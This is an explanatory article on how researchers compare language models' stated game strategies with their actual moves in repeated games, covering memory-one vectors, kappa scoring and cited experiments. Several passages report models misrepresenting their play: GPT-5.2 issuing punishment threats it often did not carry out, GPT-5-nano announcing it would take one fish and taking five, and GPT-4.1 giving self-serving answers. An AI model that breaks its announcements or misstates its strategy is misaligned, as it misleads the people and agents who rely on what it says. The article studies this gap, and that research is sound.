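# The gap between language models' stated strategies and their actual play in repeated games

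## Repeated games, strategies and the ways a model can state one

In a repeated game, the same players play for several rounds, and each can react to what the others did earlier. Economists and biologists have long used these games to study cooperation, retaliation and bargaining, and in recent years researchers have had large language models play them. A model can also state its strategy, the rule that gives its move for every possible history of play, and then make moves that break that rule.

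In a typical case, a model states that it plays tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. The other player later defects while the model cooperates, and the model cooperates again in the next round. Tit-for-tat requires a defection there, so the stated strategy does not match the model's play.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 180 people play repeated games against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and 54 of them could chat with the model before every round. Tit-for-tat was the strategy named most often in those chats. Yet when one side had threatened to punish a defection and the other side did defect, the punishment followed in only half of 108 cases. The abstract attributes this to the human participants, but the paper's counts suggest the model was mostly responsible, since humans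 made only about 14 of the roughly 560 threats in that treatment. Unless the two counts define a threat differently, GPT-5.2 made the threat in at least 94 of the 108 cases and followed through in between 43 and 57 percent of the cases where the threat was its own.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs usually come from the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Each cell gives the row player's points first.

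| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both defect for this reason get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

In a repeated game, a player who defects now can lose points later. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, and the other player cooperates until the first defection and never again after it. Cooperating throughout earns an expected 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Defecting throughout earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when δ is ½ or more. Against tit-for-tat, δ must be higher, because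 a player can defect once, cooperate through one round of punishment and then return to mutual cooperation. Over those two rounds the player earns 5 and then 0, instead of an expected 3 + 3δ, so defecting once is profitable unless δ is at least ⅔.

Two selfish players can sustain cooperation if the game is likely enough to continue, but they may not. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do, which is why Anwar and Georgalos expected talk to matter.

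In theory, cooperation unravels when players know which round is last. Defection is the better move in that round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Models mostly do not play that way. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) had five models play one another for exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 cooperated to the end, although defecting in the last round would have earned them more points.

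### Named strategies

Formally, a strategy takes the history of play and returns a probability of cooperating, which is how *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines it. A handful of strategies have names that appear throughout the literature, and in the models' own text:

- Always cooperate means cooperating in every round, whatever the other player does.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.
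- Generous tit-for-tat does the same but lets some defections pass, often one in ten.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game.
- Win-stay, lose-shift starts by cooperating, repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5, and switches after a payoff of 0 or 1.

All of these cooperate for as long as the other player does, so a game in which both players cooperate reveals little about which one a player is using. The names are also ambiguous. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, give "Tit for Two Tats" as another name for a strategy that defects in round two to test its opponent. Pal and colleagues use the same name for a rule that defects only after two defections in a row. If a model states that it plays tit for two tats, a researcher has to find out which rule the name refers to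 before checking any moves.

A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to moves. Generous tit-for-tat is mixed only after the other player defects. Mixed strategies are hard to refute because they can allow either move. One cooperative move after a defection contradicts plain tit-for-tat but fits the generous version, which can be tested only by measuring how often a player cooperates over many trials. Pal and colleagues therefore put each situation to each model fifty times. Llama 3.3 cooperated in 13 of the fifty trials in which the other player had just exploited it, while the other four models never did. The researchers used such counts to estimate memory-one strategies, which are sets of five probabilities that depend only on the previous round.

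### Games about dividing money

The prisoner's dilemma offers only two moves, so it cannot measure how much a player asks for or gives up. The dictator, ultimatum and trust games can. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests a split, and if the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. In the trust game, a sender passes some points to a receiver, the experimenter multiplies them (commonly by three), and the receiver decides how much to send back.

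A purely selfish responder in a one-round ultimatum game would accept any positive offer. People often refuse low offers, and a model can easily state the same norm but may not act on it. Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, had copies of GPT-4 split 100 dollars in each of five rounds, with instructions to show either "fairness concern" or "selfishness". Fair responders who faced selfish proposers were offered about 31 dollars on average and rejected 17.8 percent of the offers. Selfish responders rejected only 5 percent, but even the model told to care about fairness accepted most of the lopsided splits. If it had stated beforehand that it refuses unequal splits, its play would have contradicted that statement.

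In a repeated game, a rejection can be a bargaining move as much as an expression of fairness. Guo found that rejections peaked in the third round. In their reasoning, many responders accepted poor early offers in the hope of better ones, then treated rejection as a way to get a higher offer. Repetition can also change play in trust games. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more points in the repeated version than in a single round, as theory predicts, but Google's Bard did not.

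### How a language model makes a move

A language model plays a repeated game through a series of text prompts. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that later experiments have largely kept. The researchers put the payoff table into sentences, add a record of the rounds so far and a question about the next move, and send the whole text to the model. After both players have answered, the researchers add the moves and scores to the record and send a longer prompt for the next round.

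The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Akata and colleagues set it to zero, which removes nearly all the randomness, and asked for a single token, so the model could not write out its reasoning first. Guo set it to 1 and asked for reasoning before the move. Payne and Alloui-Cros also asked for a rationale, followed by the letter C or D. In these last two designs, the reasoning influences the move because the probabilities for each new token depend on the text before it. But the move is still sampled, and nothing in the procedure forces it to agree with the reasoning.

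The prompt also serves as the model's memory, so the model cannot consult anything the researchers leave out. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes thirty-round games in which the model saw only the latest ten rounds, so a defection that should set off a grim trigger could drop out of view while the punishment was still due. The model's own earlier statements can also be missing. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 to write down privately, before the first round, the strategy it intended to follow, and told it that they would never show it the text again. The declaration was then absent from the prompt when the model chose its moves. Any agreement between plan and play in such a design arises because the same model, working from the same rules, tends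 to produce compatible plans and moves.

In the chat experiment with GPT-5.2, by contrast, the model had access to the full conversation of the current game, including its own threats, when it chose each move, so forgetting cannot explain why it left so many of those threats unexecuted.

### Four kinds of statement

"The model said one thing and did another" can describe several quite different failures, depending on what sort of statement it made and when.

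In a forecast, a model predicts its own moves before play. For example, it may predict that it will cooperate in the first round or defect after a defection. If it then plays differently, its prediction was wrong, but it has broken no rule and has not misled the other players, who never saw the forecast. The private declarations that Tirapongprasert and colleagues collected are similar, although they express an intention as well as a prediction.

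In a written policy, the model states its strategy as explicit rules or program code. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) has models first describe a strategy in words and then turn it into an algorithm that makes every move. The model therefore cannot deviate from the policy during the game, but its code may not match its description. If researchers instead give a model its own rules and let it choose the moves, a mismatch occurs when the model breaks one of those rules.

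Reasoning text is whatever the model writes just before it gives its move. A mismatch occurs here when the model doesn't act on its own conclusion. For example, it writes that the other player will almost certainly defect and that defecting is therefore best, then outputs the letter for cooperation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) treats the step from belief to action as one that can fail even when the belief is sound, a failure researchers call a belief-action gap. Acting on bad reasoning is a separate problem. In one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, each match had a 75 percent chance of ending after every round. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly calculated that it should expect four rounds instead of 1.33, praised tit-for-tat on that basis and cooperated, which was consistent with its reasoning.

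An announcement is a non-binding message that tells other players what the model will do. If the model then does something else, it breaks a promise that others may have relied on. A model can break its announcement while acting exactly as its reasoning text recommends, so comparing only the reasoning with the move would miss the broken promise. In a fishing game in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), GPT-5-nano announced that it would take 1 fish and took 5. In its reasoning, it noted that the others were taking none, so taking 5, the most the rules allowed, would earn the largest payoff without emptying the lake.

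Some apparent broken promises occur because a model mislabels the options. In one game in *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude proposed that both players choose the cooperative option, then defected while its opponent cooperated, which looks like a broken promise. In another game, Claude described mutual play of Option A as cooperation, although Option A was defection under the rules. A model that mislabels the options this way could announce cooperation, defect, and still be consistent under its own labels.

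### Why researchers ask models how they would bargain

People increasingly use models as agents that negotiate and coordinate with other agents. Tirapongprasert and colleagues note that agents that seem well aligned on their own can still collude in a group. Researchers who study conflict between AI systems also worry that two agents acting for different companies or governments could miss a deal that both would have preferred to a fight. People disagree about how much such research can reduce conflict, but it requires some account of each agent's bargaining disposition, meaning its lasting tendencies in making offers, conceding, retaliating and keeping agreements.

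Observing that disposition takes a lot of play. Pal and colleagues made about 40,000 calls to five models to chart their behaviour in versions of one game, and Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 moves. Asking a model to describe its strategy takes one call. Researchers can also ask about situations that nobody can stage in a laboratory, such as a standoff with real weapons or real money at stake, and the answer is in ordinary language that a negotiator or a regulator can read.

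A single answer about strategy may still apply to fewer situations than it seems to. In the games that Akata and colleagues ran in 2023, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a player who had defected once. When the researchers added to the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round three. If it had described itself as unforgiving, that description would have been accurate only under the original prompt.

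## How a stated strategy is compared with actual moves

To check a stated strategy, a researcher uses it to predict a move for each history of play, records the moves the model makes, and counts how often the predictions match. The statement and the moves must come from the same version of the game, because a small change to the prompt can greatly change how a model plays. Pal and colleagues used a prompt that already told each model its reward was the total number of points it collected. When they added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4 went from cooperating in all fifty first-round trials to none.

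Even the size of the payoffs affects how a model plays. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same factor, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27 percent of its moves when the factor was 0.01 and in 91 percent when it was 2.

Stated strategies range from those that predict every move to those that predict almost none. "I cooperate first and then copy the other player" gives a move for every possible history of play. "I punish betrayal" gives a move for the round after a defection but leaves open how long the punishment lasts, so a researcher can score only those rounds.

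A model can also misunderstand the word "cooperate". In the same experiments, Huynh and colleagues told models either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Qwen3 235B cooperated in 7 percent of its moves when told it was cooperative and in 80 percent when told it was selfish. The researchers think this is most likely because their prompt tells the story of two prisoners, in which cooperating could mean cooperating with the police. A model that read the story this way would only seem to contradict its stated strategy, as Claude did when it took Option A to mean cooperation.

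A model may also break its stated rule only because it has misread the record of play. For example, it can't copy the other player's last move if it has lost track of what that move was. To check for this, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, quizzed three models during play about the rules, past moves and running scores, and found accuracy of 80 to 100 percent on most questions. Researchers also have to extract each move from the model's text, which can introduce errors.

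### Five probabilities

A memory-one strategy is easy to compare with play because it consists of only five probabilities of cooperating, (p0, pLL, pLR, pRL, pRR). The first, p0, applies in the first round. Each of the others applies after a particular pair of moves in the previous round, written with the player's own move first, where L is cooperation and R is defection. For example, pLR is the probability that a player cooperates after it cooperated and the other player defected.

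Tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). The table gives the other named strategies in the same form, where q is a small probability of cooperating after the other player defects. Forgiver, which Pal and colleagues add to the usual list, defects only after the other player has exploited it.

| Strategy | p0 | pLL | pLR | pRL | pRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
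| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Grim trigger fits this format even though it punishes forever, because its own last defection is enough to determine that it defects again. Rules such as "defect after two defections in a row" and "defect in the last round" don't fit.

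### Scoring twenty rounds

Suppose a model's stated strategy is tit-for-tat, and it then plays 20 rounds. It cooperates in the first round. In the remaining 19, the other player's previous move was a defection 6 times and a cooperation 13 times.

| Other player's previous move | Tit-for-tat predicts | Model cooperated | Model defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first round) | Cooperate | 1 | 0 |
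| Cooperate | Cooperate | 11 | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | 2 | 4 |

The model made the predicted move in 1 + 11 + 4 = 16 of the 20 rounds, for a raw agreement of 80 percent. Even a model that cooperated in every round, ignoring the other player, would have agreed with tit-for-tat in 14 rounds, or 70 percent.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two sets of labels, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two unrelated sequences with the same shares of each move. Here the predicted moves and the actual moves both contain 14 cooperations and 6 defections, so unrelated sequences would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time. Kappa is the observed agreement above that level divided by the maximum possible agreement above it, (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Perfect agreement would give 1, and the model that always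 cooperates would get 0.

The defection rates are more informative than either summary. The model defected after 4 of the other player's 6 defections (67 percent) and 2 of 13 cooperations (15 percent), whereas tit-for-tat requires 100 percent and zero. The model reacts to defection, but not as strictly as tit-for-tat requires. Generous tit-for-tat would allow the two unpunished defections but not the model's two defections after cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift would allow a defection after cooperation if the model had also defected in the previous round, and checking this requires sorting the rounds by the model's own last move as well.

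Six defections are too few to measure a rate well. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for 4 out of 6 runs from about 30 to 90 percent. If the model's six defections had been placed at random among the 19 later rounds, at least four of them would have followed a defection about 5 percent of the time. This is fair evidence that the model responds to the other player, but it doesn't show whether the model retaliates usually or only sometimes.

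### Histories that separate two strategies

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger play identically against a player who always cooperates, because neither has a defection to punish. They also play identically against a player who always defects, since both cooperate in the first round and defect from then on. Their vectors differ only in pRL, the entry that applies when the player has just defected and the other player has cooperated. That situation arises only if the other player defects and then returns to cooperation.

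A researcher can arrange this by programming the opponent. The table shows how four strategies respond to two scripted opponents over five rounds, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Strategy | Opponent plays C D C C C | Opponent plays C D D C C |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C C D C C | C C D D C |
| Grim trigger | C C D D D | C C D D D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C C D D D | C C D C C |
| Forgiver | C C D C C | C C D C C |

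Tit-for-tat, grim trigger, Forgiver, and win-stay, lose-shift all make the same moves for the first three rounds, including the first punishment. If the scripted opponent defects only once, tit-for-tat still plays the same moves as Forgiver, and grim trigger plays the same moves as win-stay, lose-shift. If the opponent defects twice in a row, tit-for-tat and grim trigger keep punishing for another round, while Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift return to cooperation. Using both scripts therefore distinguishes all four strategies.

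High agreement therefore means little until a researcher has counted the rounds in which another strategy would have required a different move. In the 20-round example, every round that followed mutual cooperation would have equally supported tit-for-tat, grim trigger, Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift.

### Asking for one move at a time

Researchers can describe a history of play to a model and ask for its next move, rather than wait for that history to occur in a game. Pal and colleagues did this with five models. They called the options L and R, avoided the usual vocabulary of the prisoner's dilemma, and asked for a single letter with no explanation. The table shows how often each model cooperated in fifty trials of each situation, and the named strategy the researchers considered closest.

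| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After being exploited | After exploiting | After both defected | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Roughly win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
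| Llama 3.3 | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Roughly generous tit-for-tat |

None of the five models played plain tit-for-tat under this prompt. If any had claimed to play it, most of the mismatches would have appeared in the last two situations. Claude, for example, always cooperated after mutual defection, where tit-for-tat always defects.

Researchers can also use a vector to calculate how a strategy would do against opponents the model has never met. Pal and colleagues ran tournaments between the inferred strategies under 15 versions of the game, with each strategy also playing a copy of itself. Claude's strategy won 12 of them. They also found that all five original vectors were equilibrium strategies in an infinitely long game, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's still were when the game had a 1 percent chance of ending after each round.

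The same method can test statements about how a strategy changes, such as a claim that a model forgives less when the game is likely to end soon. GPT-5 behaved roughly this way. After exploiting the other player, it cooperated in 43 of 50 trials when the game had a 1 percent chance of ending after each round, and in 9 of 50 when the chance was 50 percent. Claude gave the same answers in both cases.

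With fifty trials, the sampling error is moderate. A count of 0 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7 percent, and GPT-5's count of 27 with a rate of 40 to 67 percent. But these intervals cover only repeated sampling from one fixed prompt. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers asked about the second round of a game, calling the earlier round "the first round" instead of "the previous round". They report that the results coincide with the original ones, yet the new wording raised Llama's count after mutual defection from 28 to 50 and lowered Gemini's from 21 to 4, both larger changes than sampling error would explain.

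### What a single previous round leaves out

A prompt that describes only the previous round leaves out how the players got there. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds, some answers reversed. Claude had always cooperated after exploiting the other player when the prompt described only that round. With two rounds described, it still always cooperated after exploiting the other player if that player had exploited it one round earlier, so that its own defection was retaliation, but otherwise it never did. GPT-5 had never cooperated with a player who had just exploited it when the prompt described one round. With two rounds described, it cooperated in 46 of 50 trials if it had itself exploited that player one round earlier.

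These differences change what the answers predict for a whole game. Against the scripted opponent that defects in rounds two and three and then cooperates, Claude's answers about one previous round predict the moves C C D C C, with a quick return to cooperation. Its answers about two previous rounds predict C C D D D, with defection continuing for as long as the other player cooperates. A model that played the second way would not fit a description of itself as forgiving, although its answers to the single-round questions would support that description.

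The two-round prompt printed in the paper gives both players the same score for the latest round, even when only one of them defected. This may only be a misprint. If the models saw these scores too, their answers after one-sided defections are less reliable. However, the two sets of predictions already differ in round four, which follows a mutual defection.

Pal and colleagues ran complete games in 15 pairings, including each model against a copy of itself. When they told the models that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. In the games of exactly ten rounds, the only defections were GPT-5's, in the last round. No model faced a defection before the final round, so these games could confirm p0 and pLL but gave no evidence about the other three probabilities in each vector.

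GPT-5's final move also contradicts its own vector, in which pLL is 1. This doesn't mean GPT-5 broke its strategy, because a memory-one vector cannot account for the round number. If GPT-5 had stated that it cooperates until the last round, that statement would have described its play correctly even though the vector did not.

### Why these answers are not self-descriptions

Pal and colleagues describe their method as directly eliciting the models' strategies, but in research on people, eliciting a strategy usually means asking participants to specify a whole strategy, knowing that it is one. Romero and Rosokha (2023) distinguish this approach from inferring people's strategies from their actions.

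The models in Pal and colleagues' experiment never stated a strategy. They answered with one letter at a time, in separate calls, and the researchers assembled the answers into a strategy and named it. The researchers called Claude's strategy Forgiver, but Claude might have called it tit-for-tat if asked. The counts of these answers measure how each model moves in described situations, so they can help check a model's stated strategy but can't replace it.

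A model's answers to a scripted history differ from moves in a real game because researchers wrote the earlier rounds. They can tell a model that it has just exploited a cooperator even if it would never have done so. Claude's answers to two-round histories suggest that this matters, since its response to its own defection depended on whether the defection had been retaliation.

### Inferring a strategy from a record of play

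When the moves come from ordinary games, a researcher has to infer the strategy from an incomplete record. Economists commonly do this with strategy frequency estimation. They list candidate strategies, work out which move each one prescribes at every point in the record, and assume that each player follows one of them except for occasional errors. If the error rate is ε and a strategy matches m of n moves, the probability of the record under that strategy is (1 − ε)^m × ε^(n−m). They then look for the mix of strategies that makes all the records together most probable.

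In the 20-round example, tit-for-tat matches 16 of the model's moves and always cooperate matches 14. With an error rate of 20 percent, the two extra matches make the record (0.8/0.2)² = 16 times as probable under tit-for-tat as under always cooperate. The method would therefore favour tit-for-tat, even though the model departed from it four times.

Fontana and colleagues applied this method to three older models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Each played 100 games of 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The researchers scored how closely each model's play matched each strategy, from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores over games. Llama 3 came closest to grim trigger against every opponent. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 came closest to grim trigger against hostile opponents, and to always cooperating against opponents that cooperated more than about 60 percent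 of the time. The scores need not add up to 1, so a score of 0.6 for grim trigger does not mean that the model played it in 60 percent of games.

Random opponents are a weak test of grim trigger. Against an opponent that defects half the time, a grim player in a 100-round game cooperates for two rounds on average and defects in the other 98, so almost the whole record looks like always defect. The label then depends on a few opening moves, and it can also depend on how much of the game's history the prompt includes. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 kept defecting when its prompt included only the latest ten rounds, but drifted back to complete cooperation after about round 50 when the prompt included the full history.

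The list of candidate strategies can affect the result even more than the data. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber estimated that 55 percent of the participants in one part of a human experiment by the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette played tit-for-tat. Breitmoser analysed data from the same part and estimated that 90 percent played a single mixed strategy called semi-grim, which cooperates with the same middling probability after any round in which exactly one player defected. A test of whether a language model plays tit-for-tat could give either answer, depending on whether semi-grim is on the list.

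### Trained classifiers

Huynh and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. They generated several hundred thousand ten-round games in which programs played these strategies against random opponents, either without errors or with errors in 5 percent of moves. On new games of this kind, the network identified the right strategy 98.5 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 93.6 percent when the programs made errors in 10 percent of their moves, and to 81.1 percent when they did so in 20 percent. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

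These figures apply to players that use one of the four strategies, but most of the language models' games fit none of them exactly. Before using the network, the researchers checked each record against the four rules. Some records fit one rule, and some fit several, as ten rounds of mutual cooperation do. When a record fit none of the rules, the network labeled it with the strategy it most resembled. Such records received 94.6 percent of the network's tit-for-tat labels and 97.1 percent of its win-stay, lose-shift labels. The researchers treat the labels only as a measure of resemblance.

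The distance from the nearest rule is more informative. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano broke their nearest rule about twice in ten rounds, a rate at which the network's accuracy had dropped to 81 percent even on genuine examples. A player flipping a coin would break the nearer of always cooperate and always defect 3.8 times on average, and would break the nearest rule less often with two more to choose from. Two violations in ten rounds is therefore better than chance, but it is weak support for a model's claim to be playing tit-for-tat.

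Huynh and colleagues also measured directly how much each model reacts to the other player. From the last four numbers of the vector, they calculated two quantities:

- Reciprocity is the average rise in cooperation when the other player has just cooperated, ½[(pLL + pRL) − (pLR + pRR)].
- Persistence is the average rise when the player itself has just cooperated, ½[(pLL + pLR) − (pRL + pRR)].

Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. All five models in the main analysis had higher persistence than reciprocity, and Qwen's reciprocity was negative.

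Pooling may explain part of that result, so it may be weaker evidence than it looks against any claim by these models to be copying the other player. If a model always cooperates in one game and always defects in another, the pooled record shows a player that repeats its own last move, although the model followed a fixed rule within each game. About 60 percent of Qwen's and Grok's records were all cooperation or all defection. Checking one model's statement about one game requires the rates from that game, or from games that the model played under the same statement.

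### Comparing plans and play in people

Dal Bó and Fréchette made this comparison with people in their 2019 paper *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Participants first played repeated games, choosing each move themselves. Later they wrote plans that gave a move for each situation, which then determined their moves. Most of the plans were always-defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The economists then tried to recover the strategies statistically from the participants' round-by-round choices, which worked fairly well, but only under certain conditions. These participants had experience of the game when they wrote their plans, whereas Gemma 3 had none when Tirapongprasert and colleagues asked it to declare its strategy before the first round.

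## Asking a model in advance how it will play

The simplest way to find out how a model will play is to ask it before the game. The model can forecast particular moves, such as how many dollars it will send in round four, or describe itself more generally, for example by claiming to value fairness. It usually has no record of its earlier games, so it has to answer from what it learned in training.

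### Forecasting moves in a trust game

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compared models' forecasts with their moves in a six-round trust game. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B (B stands for billions of parameters). Each model played an invented character with an age, a job, political views and personality traits, and forecast that character's moves. In every round, the model had 10 dollars and decided how much to send to a partner, and the researchers tripled that amount. The partner followed a fixed rule. It returned 1, 3 or 5 dollars, depending on the version of the game, or everything it had received if that was less.

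The researchers scored the forecasts by their mean absolute error, the average gap in dollars between forecast and move:

MAE = (1/R) × (|ŝ₁ − s₁| + |ŝ₂ − s₂| + … + |ŝ_R − s_R|)

Here R is the number of rounds, ŝ is the amount the model forecast for a round and s is the amount it sent. If a model forecast 5 dollars for each of three rounds and then sent 5, 3 and 8, its error would be (0 + 2 + 3)/3, or about 1.67 dollars.

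The error grew almost steadily as the forecasts reached from one round ahead to six. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B with the partners that returned 3 and 5 dollars, where the error stayed flat or fell slightly. The researchers suggest that uncertainty builds up over longer horizons, but little in this game was uncertain, because the forecasting prompt described the partner's rule and every round started afresh with 10 dollars. A player interested only in money would be no harder to forecast in round six than in round one, since it would send the same amount each time: 2 dollars to the partner that returns 5, 1 dollar to the partner that returns 3, and at most 1 dollar to the partner that returns 1.

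Some forecasts were poorly reasoned. In one printed example, with the partner that returns 1 dollar, the model forecast sending nothing in round one and 3 dollars in round two. It explained the 3 dollars as a test of the partner's trustworthiness, although the forecasting prompt had already given the partner's rule. As printed, the prompt for making a move included the record of earlier rounds but not the rule, so the model had to work it out as it played. That could explain errors in the first rounds, but not why they grew later, when the rule was clear from the record.

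These are small models from 2024, and they were predicting how characters they portrayed would behave. A model could accurately predict its own usual behaviour and still fail to predict how it would portray a 25-year-old Catholic from Arkansas.

### Putting a model's beliefs back into the prompt

Mannekote and colleagues also asked each model which kinds of people would send more money in a single round, such as whether more educated people would. They then had the model play 50 characters and ranked the groups by the average amount sent. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. When the question included the rules of the game, the median correlation across nine traits was 0.40 to 0.50. Leaving the rules out raised it to 0.80 for Gemma and the smaller Llama.

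In further runs, the researchers put beliefs into the prompt before the model played, using either the model's own ranking or an altered version of it. The table shows how closely play matched the ranking in the prompt or, in the first row, the model's earlier answer.

| Beliefs in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | Below 0.01 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
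| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Reminding the Llamas of their own beliefs made their play much more consistent with those beliefs, but the same reminder removed what consistency Gemma had. The Llamas followed the altered rankings less closely than their own, so they weren't simply obeying whatever the prompt contained. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model will carry out a strategy just because the prompt includes it.

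The correlations are coarse, however. Citizenship has only two values in this experiment, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1, and personality traits have only three values. The smaller Llama matched heavily altered rankings better than slightly altered ones, which suggests the results are quite noisy. The rankings also compare groups of characters, so they are weaker evidence about forecasting than the six-round games are.

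### Principles and concrete choices

A model's description of itself as fair or reciprocal does not specify a particular move, so researchers have to decide which choices would contradict it. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 23 questions of principle, each worded in eleven ways. One question was whether employees should be paid according to how much they contribute. They then presented 124 concrete cases, each with two options that stood for competing principles.

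The study measured the deviation between a model's abstract and concrete choices as |P(A | context) − P(A)|. P(A) is how often the model chose its preferred principle in the abstract, and P(A | context) is how often it chose the matching option in concrete cases. A model that chose a principle in 9 of 11 abstract questions and the matching option in 5 of 10 concrete cases would have a deviation of |0.50 − 0.82|, or 0.32.

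The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini. For reciprocity, which matters most in repeated games, it was 0.617 for GPT-4.1 and 0.288 for Gemini. For equality and fairness, it was 0.203 for GPT-4.1 and 0.248 for Gemini. The abstract mentions four models, but the paper describes tests of three. The researchers left the third, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, out of the comparison because 84 percent of its answers to the general questions were neutral.

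Not all of these deviations are contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that pay should follow contribution. In the matching cases, either a colleague or the model itself had contributed 5 percent less but insisted on an equal bonus, and the model had to choose the motive. It chose self-interest for the colleague and the difficulty of measuring performance for itself. This pattern is self-serving, but it doesn't contradict the principle, because the cases asked about motives rather than how pay should work. Each principle also had only about five concrete cases, so a single answer could move the result by 20 percentage points.

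Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the concrete cases were also hypothetical, so the models never faced the consequences of a choice. In their own experiments, 20 models had to perform the task they chose. Repeated games partly avoid this objection because each move changes the score and what the other player does next.

The way researchers ask also affects the size of the gap. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 models and let them answer neutrally when stating a preference. This removed many weak preferences, and the remaining ones matched the models' forced choices much better. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the concrete choices too, the correlation fell to around zero or below because so many answers were neutral. Putting a model's stated preferences into its prompt did not reliably improve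 the match, in line with the mixed results for Gemma and the Llamas.

Mannekote and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length might act more consistently with their beliefs. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested a related idea on 4,941 everyday dilemmas. They asked a model whether advice on each dilemma should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values, such as security and achievement. The model then wrote its advice, once directly and once after four steps of reasoning, and other models judged which values the advice supported. A perfect match between the model's stated positions and its advice would score 1, and random labels score about 0.30.

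GPT-4o scored 0.451 without the reasoning steps and 0.422 with them. On a subset of 500 dilemmas, reasoning lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.477 to 0.432 and that of Qwen3-8B from 0.442 to 0.399, but raised that of Gemini 3 Flash from 0.477 to 0.498. These changes are small compared with the mismatch already present without reasoning. The scoring also exaggerates that mismatch, because the researchers treated a value that the advice did not mention as neutral, and advice that leaves out most of a model's stated values doesn't necessarily go against them.

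### Predicting games from choices and surveys

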